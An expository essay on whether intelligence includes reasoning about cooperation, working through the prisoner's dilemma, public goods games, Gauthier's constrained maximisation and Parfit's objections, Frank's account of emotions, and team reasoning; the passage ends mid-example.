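# Does intelligence include reasoning about cooperation, and does the same ability serve self-interest?

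## What the question asks and the games used to study it

Reasoning about cooperation means working out how the members of a group should act so that all of them do well. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how this ability relates to intelligence. Some think a mind without it could not be generally intelligent. Others think it is one skill among many, and add that it also makes a person better able to cheat.

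The same observation about a person, and the same prediction drawn from it, can help someone cooperate with that person or take advantage of them. For example, four people in a shared house take turns cleaning the kitchen. One of them, Dana, has noticed that Ben dislikes mess more than the others do and would rather clean up than start an argument. She can use this to keep the arrangement going by making sure that Ben's turn never falls after a party and by asking him now and then whether the rota still seems fair, because he won't raise it himself. Or she can skip her own turn in a busy week, knowing that Ben will do the work and keep quiet.

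People often confuse three claims when they argue about cases like this. The definition claim is that an agent that cannot reason about cooperation is not generally intelligent. The origin claim is that intelligence evolved at least partly to handle social life. The success claim is that an intelligent agent does best for itself by cooperating.

Evidence for one of these claims does not settle another. The origin claim concerns the past. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, but flight can be explained without mentioning warmth. Similarly, primates may have become intelligent by dealing with one another, yet a mind today might be intelligent without any social sense. Conversely, cooperative reasoning could be an essential part of general intelligence even if hunting and tool-making had produced most of the rest.

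The success claim is separate because cooperating is different from reasoning about cooperation. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists microbial communities among the places where biologists observe cooperation, and microbes presumably do not reason. Success is also a poor sign of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring. Evidence that careful cheats prosper would count against the success claim but might support the origin claim, since animals surrounded by clever cheats would benefit from being cleverer themselves.

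Even if Dana understands what would be good for the whole house, she may not want to bring it about, and she may not be skilled at profiting from housemates who do their share. A conscientious but unworldly person can see what the rota requires and want to honour it, yet be incapable of exploiting Ben. A confidence trickster understands honest dealing at least as well, because the trick depends on imitating it, but has no wish to deal honestly.

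Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for assessing artificial general intelligence. They separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and aim to measure only what it can do. Their list of social skills includes cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. They note that the last two could be considered harmful, depending on the context, but still count them as abilities. Under this framework, a system that is better at deception is therefore more socially capable, other things equal.

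### Definitions of intelligence

Whether the definition claim is true depends a good deal on how one defines intelligence. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) offered a deliberately wide definition: an animal shows intelligence when it "modifies his behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence". By "valid" Humphrey meant only that the inference is logically sound. The definition does not specify how the animal benefits or whether anyone else does. Dana's inference about Ben therefore qualifies however she uses it. An animal that reasoned well about where the ripe fruit will be, but never about its neighbours, would also be intelligent by this standard. Humphrey's definition therefore does not support the definition claim, although Humphrey went on to defend a version of the origin claim.

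Humphrey kept his formula bare to avoid a circular definition. Another psychologist, Alice Heim, had defined intelligence in terms of grasping a situation and responding "appropriately". Humphrey pointed out that if "appropriately" means "adaptively", the definition already contains the answer to what intelligence is good for. The success claim has the same problem if "intelligent" is defined to include getting good results, because the claim is then true by definition and shows nothing about cooperation.

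Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also collected more than seventy other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and theirs remains one of the main reference points. In the formal version, the environment sends the agent a reward signal, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The definition doesn't restrict what earns reward, so an environment could reward the agent for settling a quarrel or for defrauding a pensioner. The final score combines the agent's results across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

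Some of those environments contain other agents, so an agent with no grasp of cooperation would lose some points in them, but it could make those points up in other environments. Legg and Hutter also insist that intelligence is the effect of an agent's capacities rather than any particular set of them, which fits badly with the idea that one capacity is indispensable. It is more plausible to claim only that an agent poor at social reasoning is less intelligent than it might be, by an amount that depends on how much of its world consists of other agents.

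The claim that intelligence by definition includes reasoning about cooperation has more support when the standard is human ability. Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, one of which is social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can manage. *A Definition of AGI* likewise uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Educated adults can work out what a fair rota looks like, so a machine that could not would fall short of that standard. This support is modest, though, because it shows only that cooperative reasoning is a human ability, and a human standard would seem to give a lower score to a brilliant creature that had always lived alone.

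Other writers want the definition to include judging one's goals as well as reaching them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given goals, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on those goals and perhaps revise them. Their example is a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand, who could still come to wonder whether it was worth doing. If general intelligence includes this ability, an agent that could not consider whether its aims were good for others would lack part of it, which comes close to the definition claim. It doesn't follow that an agent that did consider this would change its aims. Whether it would is the subject of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go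 with more or less any final goal.

The psychologist Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, goes much further and argues that intelligence in the biological sense must help a species, or at least a line of genes, to survive. He had once defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, a definition Legg and Hutter quote as close to their own. As evidence for his later view, he lists things that clever people have done: warming the climate, polluting the air, building nuclear weapons and overusing antibiotics. He had tried adding wisdom to his theory as one ingredient among several, but found this insufficient because the inventor of a weapon that could end civilisation would still count as fairly intelligent on the strength of the other ingredients.

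Sternberg's definition fully supports the definition claim, but it merges understanding with conduct. On this view, someone who fully understands how a factory's smoke affects the neighbours, and runs it anyway for the money, is unintelligent. Most people would call that person greedy instead. Sternberg considers this reply and grants that it may be largely correct about general intelligence as tests measure it, but not about adaptive intelligence. A later paper on the theory, *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, raises the objection that "adaptive competence" might be a better name. The objection seems right for this report's purposes, because if bad conduct is unintelligent by definition, one can no longer ask whether intelligence also serves bad conduct.

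### The prisoner's dilemma

To study the success claim, researchers need situations where they can count what each choice earns. They mostly use social dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. In the simplest, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (withhold cooperation). Each receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

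*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) uses the payoffs T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 7 and cooperating earns 6. If the other player defects, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Defecting earns one more point either way, so a player who cares only about points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. But if both players reason this way, each earns 2 instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

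Game theorists call this result a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 2 to 1. Under mutual cooperation, either player could move from 6 to 7 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player could move from 1 to 2 by defecting. An equilibrium is not necessarily the best outcome for the players. Here, both would get 6 instead of 2 if they cooperated.

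### Playing again

The reasoning changes when the same two people may meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, written δ, of another round. Suppose also that both players use a rule called grim trigger, under which each cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever.

Against such a partner, a player who defects gains one point at once (7 instead of 6) and loses four points in every round after that (2 instead of 6). Everything turns on how many further rounds there are likely to be. With a continuation chance of δ, the expected number is δ/(1−δ). At δ = 0.2 that comes to a quarter of a round, and a quarter of four points is one point, so the expected loss exactly cancels the gain. At δ = 0.5 the player can expect one further round and would give up four points to gain one. In general, cooperation holds when

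δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which here is (7 − 6)/(7 − 2), or 0.2. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition in rescaled payoffs. The threshold is low in this example because the temptation is small. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for T, R and P, as in *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025), it rises to 0.5.

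It matters that the players don't know when the game will end. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that if both players know that the tenth round, for example, is the last, both defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot earn cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument assumes that players are free to reconsider at each round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) drops that assumption. Each player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger and applies it at every point in the game, so nobody can plan to defect only in the last round. Under that restriction, players can cooperate even when they know which round is last, provided the game is long enough for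 the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting.

Cooperation is not inevitable, even when the ending is uncertain and δ is high. If a partner will defect in every round whatever happens, cooperating earns 1 instead of 2 and doesn't change later rounds, so the best reply is to defect in every round too. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) counts constant defection among the equilibria of the endlessly repeated game, along with others in which both players always cooperate. Two perfectly rational players could end up in either.

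Experiments with people support this. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers. The 2,415 participants played many repeated games, so they had time to learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round when the payoffs put the threshold at one third. With a continuation chance of about 0.9, the estimate rises from 62 per cent in a participant's first game to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. With a chance of about 0.1, it falls from 49 per cent to 20 per cent. People seem to learn which kind of situation they are in. But a continuation chance above the threshold was not enough to make most participants cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was a reasonable choice even for someone quite unsure what the partner would do.

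Which strategy does best also depends on how the other players behave. In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, people who cooperate unconditionally do equally well, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, unconditional defectors can invade by exploiting them. García and van Veelen show that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilized in a similar way, however sophisticated the strategies, and their simulated populations drift between cooperation and defection without settling. A strong form of the success claim, that a clever agent always does best by cooperating, therefore fails even in the repeated game.

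### Larger groups

The standard model for groups, such as the four people in Dana's kitchen, is the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing.

Four players each have 10 coins and can put any number of them into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each share is 15. The contributors end with 15 coins, while the fourth player ends with 25 after adding the share to the 10 coins kept. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. Each coin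 contributed returns only half a coin to the contributor, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium in a single round is for all four to contribute nothing.

Repetition helps here as well, and *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* extends its argument about punishment from pairs to groups. If all four players contribute until somebody holds back and then stop for good, a free-rider gains 5 coins once and loses 10 in each later round, so the threshold for δ is one third. But a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also takes money from the two who did nothing wrong.

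### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. It includes recognising that others may hold false beliefs and that they have views about one's own intentions. Burnell and colleagues value it for predicting and explaining behaviour, and predictions are as useful for cheating someone as for helping them. Humphrey similarly argued that a monkey or ape gains both by preserving its group and by outmanoeuvring the other members, and has to predict their behaviour to do either. He treated sympathy as a separate tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own, so Dana can understand Ben's mind very well and still have little sympathy for him.

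In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this ability doesn't help a player, because defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does. It becomes useful when the game repeats, because a player then has to judge whether the partner will return cooperation and whether the partner would notice a defection, forgive it, or retaliate. Ben reliably cleans the kitchen he shares with Dana and never retaliates, so she can skip her turns without losing his help. If she learned instead that he would stop cleaning for good after she missed one turn, she would have a selfish reason to do her share.

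## Gauthier's case that a rational agent keeps its agreements

Dana's selfish reason to do her share disappears if she will never see Ben again. Suppose she is moving abroad on Sunday. Ben took her turn in the kitchen last week, and in return she promised to take his on Saturday. Nothing bad will happen to her if she leaves on Friday night instead. Does she have any reason to keep her promise if she cares only about her own good?

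Thomas Hobbes took up this question in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* titled "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks edition). He gave the sceptical side to a character known as the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking them is unjust. But since each person has to look after himself, the Foole asks why it should be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits the person who breaks it.

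Hobbes's main remedy is a government that punishes people who break covenants by more than they stand to gain. That doesn't help in Dana's case, where nobody will punish her. For cases where the other person has already performed, Hobbes also argues that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. Someone who breaks a covenant can therefore stay in the group only through the others' mistake. Hobbes thinks it unreasonable to stake one's safety on mistakes one can't foresee, even if one gets lucky and prospers.

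This argument works against someone who cheats openly. Hobbes writes that whoever breaks a covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but someone who cheats in secret declares nothing. A cheat can also sometimes foresee other people's mistakes. Dana has lived with Ben long enough to know that he won't complain, and the people she meets abroad will never hear about the kitchen.

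A century later, David Hume described a cheat of this careful kind in the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, so he generally keeps the rules and breaks them only when he can gain a lot without doing society much damage. Hume conceded that it would be hard to find an answer such a man would accept. His own answer appealed mostly to feelings. Honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to make up for it, and they value their peace of mind. He added that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to some larger temptation and permanently lose their reputation.

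The warning about temptation is a prediction, and it won't hold for a sufficiently disciplined knave. The appeal to feelings explains why honest people stay honest, but it doesn't identify any mistake in the knave's reasoning. If Hume is right, the knave, like the confidence trickster, lacks only the wish to deal honestly.

### Choosing a disposition

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) wanted an answer that would also apply to someone without those feelings. He assumed that rational agents try to get as much utility as they can, which measures how well an outcome satisfies a person's considered preferences. Those preferences need not include concern for others. He then asked which disposition such an agent would be better off having.

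A straightforward maximiser is disposed to choose whatever gives it the most utility on each occasion. A constrained maximiser is disposed to give up some utility to carry out a fair joint plan, provided it expects the others to do their parts. Gauthier defined fairness by what each party concedes, measured as a fraction of the most it could hope to gain from a deal. The fair plan keeps the largest of these fractions as small as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players have identical payoffs, the fair plan is for both to cooperate.

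A constrained maximiser defects against anyone it expects to defect, so it isn't a dupe. A straightforward maximiser may cooperate too, but only to protect future earnings. Both might play tit-for-tat with the same partner for years. But if both players know which round is the last, the straightforward maximiser defects in it, while a constrained maximiser who trusts its partner still cooperates. Dana's Saturday is such a last round.

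The case for constraint is easiest to see when agents are transparent, meaning that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two arguments that Gauthier considered about such agents. In the one he accepted, constrained maximisers cooperate only with one another, so a straightforward maximiser never gets the chance to exploit them. The one he rejected resembles the usual case for defecting. It holds that a straightforward maximiser does at least as well as a constrained one whether or not other people cooperate, and does better whenever it can exploit someone. This treats other people's behaviour as fixed, but transparent agents decide whether to cooperate by looking at the other agent's disposition.

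### When constraint pays

Gauthier supposed that people are "translucent" rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with some accuracy but not with certainty. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how often people judge correctly.

In Gauthier's single prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 for exploiting the other, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if both defect, and 0 for being exploited, where 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Constrained maximisers make up a share r of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, with probability q it mistakes the other player for a constrained maximiser and the other player exploits it. Otherwise both defect.

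Everyone can therefore expect u′, plus or minus whatever comes from cooperation and exploitation:

Constrained maximiser: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

Straightforward maximiser: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and then has a chance p of raising its payoff from u′ to u″. With probability 1 − r it meets a straightforward maximiser, and then has a chance q of dropping from u′ to 0. A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting constrained ones. It meets one with probability r and then succeeds with probability q, which raises its payoff from u′ to 1.

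Constraint pays when the first total is larger than the second, which means that

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′.

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The ratio p/q measures how well people read one another. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term depends on how much a constrained maximiser loses to cheats, and it grows as cheats become more common.

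If u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, exploiting someone gains twice as much as cooperating, so the first term is 2. When half the population is constrained, the second term, (1 − r)/r, is 1, so constraint is worthwhile only if p/q is greater than 3. The required ratio rises quickly as constrained maximisers become rarer. The last column of the table gives the highest rate of exploitation at which constraint could still be worthwhile, even if constrained maximisers always recognised one another.

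| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p = 1, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 1% |

Suppose that p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If only a quarter is constrained, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.35 and the straightforward one 0.37. The two do equally well when one third is constrained. Whether an honest disposition benefits someone therefore depends on how many others share it, even if that person's ability to judge character stays the same.

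This creates a difficulty for an argument about rational choice. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but concludes that it applies only to a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r is the result of all their choices and nobody can know it beforehand. With the numbers above, an entirely constrained population is stable, because its members expect 0.60 and someone who switched would expect 0.47. An entirely straightforward population is also stable, because its members expect 0.33 and a lone constrained maximiser would expect 0.27. Everyone would be better off in the constrained population, but self-interest alone gives each person no reason to expect it. One proposal for how they could reach it is team reasoning, in which people ask "what should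 we do?" and then do their part in the answer.

### Skilled pretenders

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that seeming trustworthy while remaining self-interested would be more profitable than either of Gauthier's dispositions. In the half-constrained population above, an unusually good actor who could exploit constrained maximisers 40 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 20, would expect 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the constrained maximisers. If all the cheats became this good, p/q would fall to 2, and constrained maximisers would do no better than cheats, however many people practised constraint.

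Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent to keep up such a pretence. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up this claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely probably outweigh the losses from keeping promises that one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what those benefits are if nobody detects the insincerity. A clear conscience might be one, but then the argument again depends on feelings that Hume's knave doesn't have.

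Parfit seems right about this. Some people lie better than others, and the best liars have the least to gain from becoming trustworthy. Theory of mind lowers q when honest people use it and raises q when knaves do. Biologists have simulated a similar contest in populations where cheats can hide their intentions.

Even perfect transparency wouldn't remove every difficulty for constrained maximisation. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading one another's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that such programs can get stuck, because each may need to determine the other's move before choosing its own. Danielson nevertheless wrote an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, but defects against programs that always defect.

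Danielson's other successful program, a "reciprocal cooperator", cooperates only if the other program would cooperate in return but would defect if the reciprocal cooperator defected. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against most of these opponents, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. Ben is close to an unconditional cooperator, because he cleans the kitchen whatever Dana does. A reciprocal cooperator in Dana's place would skip her turn even if Ben could read her mind. So Gauthier's reasoning gives a self-interested agent a motive to deal fairly with people who would otherwise withhold their cooperation, but not with people who are too meek to withhold it or have nothing to offer.

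### Good dispositions that lead to bad acts

Suppose Dana lies so badly that Ben would have seen through an insincere promise, so she was better off being trustworthy when she made the deal. Now it is Saturday, and cleaning the kitchen will take her an afternoon and bring her no benefit. Gauthier holds that it is still rational for her to clean it, because the act comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit accepts that the disposition may be worth having, but denies that this makes the act rational.

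Parfit's main counterexample has two men on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off, hoping to make the other his slave. The second man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. He manages this, but then the man with the bomb, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse to give him the coconut, even though he will die.

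Gauthier at first accepted this, remarking "We are unmoved." He later revised his view to allow people to abandon a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit then altered the story so that the man's disposition to ignore threats had once saved his life, and so had done him good on balance. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Even Gauthier's revised view implies that he should refuse.

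Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring that the disposition still benefit the agent at the moment of acting. The man may then hand over the coconut. But Dana may also leave on Friday night, because her trustworthiness helped her when she was making the deal and is now only a disadvantage. It would still help her if she were negotiating with someone else who could tell whether she was trustworthy, but some promises come due when nothing else depends on being trustworthy. Parfit therefore seems to leave Gauthier with a choice between a principle that can require a pointless death and one that permits the Foole's breach.

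Gauthier also defended his view in an article on nuclear deterrence. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy, one can't consistently call the acts it requires irrational. A country might be safer if it sincerely intends to retaliate against an attack, and on his view retaliating would then be rational too, even if it were pointless by that time. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention. The intention deters the enemy, and retaliating after deterrence has failed adds nothing to its effect. Similarly, Ben did Dana's cleaning last week because he could see that she meant her promise, and her keeping it now can't affect his decision.

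This part of the dispute matters less for the success claim than for Gauthier's theory of rationality. Parfit agrees that it may be in people's interest to make themselves trustworthy, even though they will sometimes lose by it later. If other people can read dispositions well enough, those who keep their promises will do better than those who don't, whether or not each act of keeping a promise is rational. But Gauthier wanted to show that the Foole makes a mistake at the moment he breaks his covenant, and his argument doesn't establish that.

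### Emotions as visible commitments

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions explain how a self-interested person could come to have a disposition that holds on Saturday, and how Ben could see it beforehand. Gauthier's formula and Parfit's examples explain neither. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. People also find it hard to blush or stop blushing at will, so their faces and voices give others some evidence of what they feel. Honest people can then seek one another out and profit from dealings that would be too risky with a stranger.

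Frank thought that anger could work similarly for threats. In one of his examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, whose owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. If the owner is coolly self-interested, he won't prosecute, and a thief who knows this can safely take the briefcase. If the thief knows that the owner would be furious and prosecute without stopping to calculate the cost, he leaves it alone.

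Some evidence suggests that people are translucent in the way that Frank's and Gauthier's arguments both require. In experiments Frank reported, strangers talked for about half an hour and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. They predicted one another's choices better than chance, but made many mistakes. The student volunteers had little reason to practise deception, however, so this is weak evidence about how well people would detect a professional swindler.

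Frank expected cheating to persist alongside honesty. Checking a partner's character takes effort and is hardly worthwhile when nearly everyone is honest, so cheats do well. As cheats multiply, checking becomes worthwhile and their advantage shrinks. In his model, the population settles into a mixture in which honest people and cheats do equally well.

Guilt also gives Dana a more ordinary reason to clean the kitchen. If breaking the promise would bother her for longer than an afternoon, she is better off keeping it, and even Parfit could call that rational in terms of self-interest. This argument repeats Hume's answer to the knave and adds an explanation of why such feelings might benefit the person who has them. But it doesn't give people a reason to keep their promises if they feel no guilt and can imitate those who do.

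Gauthier and Frank therefore support the success claim only conditionally. Keeping agreements can benefit an agent even in a single encounter, if others can read its disposition and enough of them are willing to cooperate. This doesn't show that the cleverest agent does best by being trustworthy, since it may be clever enough to pretend.

Gauthier's argument gives little support to the definition claim, because a straightforward maximiser can work out a fair plan as well as a constrained maximiser can. An agent that couldn't work out such plans would miss many profitable deals, but this makes cooperative reasoning useful, not part of intelligence itself. The argument doesn't address the origin claim, since it isn't about how minds evolved. Frank's account is partly evolutionary, but it explains why people have feelings such as guilt and anger, which commit a person precisely because they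 don't depend on calculation.

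## Choosing as a group: the Hi-Lo game and team reasoning

Self-interest alone gives Gauthier's agents no reason to expect cooperation from one another. A similar problem arises in the Hi-Lo game, even though nobody can gain by cheating. Two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

Suppose Dana and Ben lose each other in town and have left their phones at home. Each could wait in a warm café or at a cold bus stop, and they both know they both prefer the café. Almost anyone would go to the café. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that the economist Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two versions of this game, called Hi-Lo. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 chose High. Standard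 game theory has difficulty explaining why High is the right choice.

### The trouble with best replies

In standard game theory, a player looks for the best reply to what the other player is likely to do. If Ben will go to the café with probability p, going there is worth 2p to Dana and going to the bus stop is worth 1 − p. The café is therefore better whenever p is more than one third.

Dana has to estimate p. Ben is as rational as she is and wants the same thing, so he will go to the café if he thinks she is likely enough to go. But whether she goes depends on her estimate of p. If they both expect High, they should both choose High, but the same is true of Low, since a player who switched to High alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and knowing that Ben is rational doesn't tell Dana which one to expect.

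She has no idea what Ben will do, so she might treat his two options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 on average and Low is worth a half. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this argument fallacious. Ben can reason the same way, and then he will certainly choose High, which contradicts her assumption that he is equally likely to choose either. The argument still leads to the right choice, and real people may well think this way, but two players can't reason like this if each knows that the other is fully rational.

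### Asking "what should we do?"

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a different account, team reasoning. A team reasoner looks for the combination of choices that would be best for the group, then does her own part in it.

Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with explicit premises. Dana and Ben each identify with the pair, meaning each thinks of it as a single agent with a single aim. Each wants the pair to do as well as possible, and one combination of choices is better for the pair than any other. All this is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. So each should choose their part of the best combination. In Hi-Lo that combination is High and High, so Dana goes to the café. She doesn't have to predict Ben's choice first, so she avoids the circle.

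The same argument recommends cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the pair. Gold and Sugden hold that this argument and the usual one for defecting are both valid, but start from different premises about who is acting. The argument for defecting is about how an individual should pursue her own aims, while the argument for cooperating is about how the members of a group should pursue the group's aims. On this view, individual reasoning is the special case of a group with one member.

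Team reasoning is more than caring about the other player's payoff. In Hi-Lo, Dana and Ben always receive equal payoffs. Even if Dana cares about Ben's payoff as well as her own, the possible outcomes are still worth 2, 1 and 0 to her, however she weighs the two. Gold and Colman conclude that no amount of concern for others can solve the game.

Concern for others does change a prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be enough. Take the payoffs T = 7, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 0, where P and S differ from those used earlier. Suppose that each player wants the average payoff to be as high as possible:

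| Average payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5 | 4 |

If Ben cooperates, Dana should cooperate, because 6 is more than 3.5. If he defects, she should defect, because 4 is more than 3.5. The game has become a version of Hi-Lo, and two benevolent players could both defect because each expects the other to. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) finds the same weakness in theories that explain cooperation by a dislike of inequality or a wish to return kindness. Such motives can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection usually remains one too.

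### When only some people reason as a team

Dana may not know whether Ben thinks of the two of them as a group. Bacharach held that whether people think this way depends on how the situation strikes them, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit, and that they don't choose it. He thought that Hi-Lo normally prompts people to think as "we", but that a prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice that the other could double-cross her. He used this to explain why typically 40 to 50 per cent of strangers cooperate when they play a single prisoner's dilemma for money.

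In his version, each player independently has a probability w of reasoning as a team member, and otherwise defects. Team reasoners know w, and look for the policy that gives the group the best result on average, allowing for members who won't follow it. With the payoffs above, a policy of cooperating has three possible results:

- With probability w², both players are team reasoners. Both cooperate, and the average payoff is 6.
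- With probability 2w(1 − w), only one is. That player cooperates, the other defects, and the average is 3.5.
- With probability (1 − w)², neither is. Both defect, and the average is 4.

The expected average is therefore

6w² + 3.5 × 2w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)²
= 6w² + 7w − 7w² + 4 − 8w + 4w²
= 3w² − w + 4.

If team reasoners defect as well, the average is always 4. Cooperating gives a higher average when 3w² − w is more than 0, that is, when w is more than 1/3. At w = 0.2, cooperating gives an average of 3.92, so the group does better if its team reasoners defect. At w = 0.5, cooperating gives 4.25. The threshold for p in Hi-Lo was also 1/3, but this is a coincidence.

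The threshold exists only because a lone cooperator lowers the average payoff, from 4 to 3.5. With the earlier payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1, a lone cooperator raises the average from 2 to 4, so one of Bacharach's team reasoners would cooperate even with someone certain to defect, losing one point so that the other player gains five.

Sugden rejects this. He thinks people reason as a team for their mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off because of it, and nobody acts on it without good reason to believe the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare accepting this kind of reasoning to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Sugden's version seems closer to what most people mean by cooperation, though it can't explain why some people knowingly make sacrifices for groups that let them down.

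### Superrationality and virtual bargaining

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s without appealing to a group. He argued that two perfectly logical players in identical positions must reach the same answer. So they will either both cooperate or both defect, and since each prefers mutual cooperation, each should cooperate. He called this superrationality. A superrational player can be entirely selfish, but must believe that the other player reasons the same way.

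Gold and Colman discuss a standard objection that arguments of this kind confuse evidence with causes. If Dana and Ben think alike, her decision to cooperate is good evidence that he will cooperate, but it doesn't cause him to. Whatever he does, she would earn more by defecting. Some philosophers still defend this use of evidence, but most decision theorists reject it. Team reasoning avoids the objection because a team reasoner evaluates the two choices together, as parts of one plan, rather than treating her own choice as evidence of the other player's.

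In virtual bargaining, people ask what they would agree to do if they could talk, and then act as if they had agreed. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) illustrates this with experiments by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues. Three boxes each hold either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which costs them both points. One player can see inside the boxes and may put a single token on one of them. The other then decides which boxes to open.

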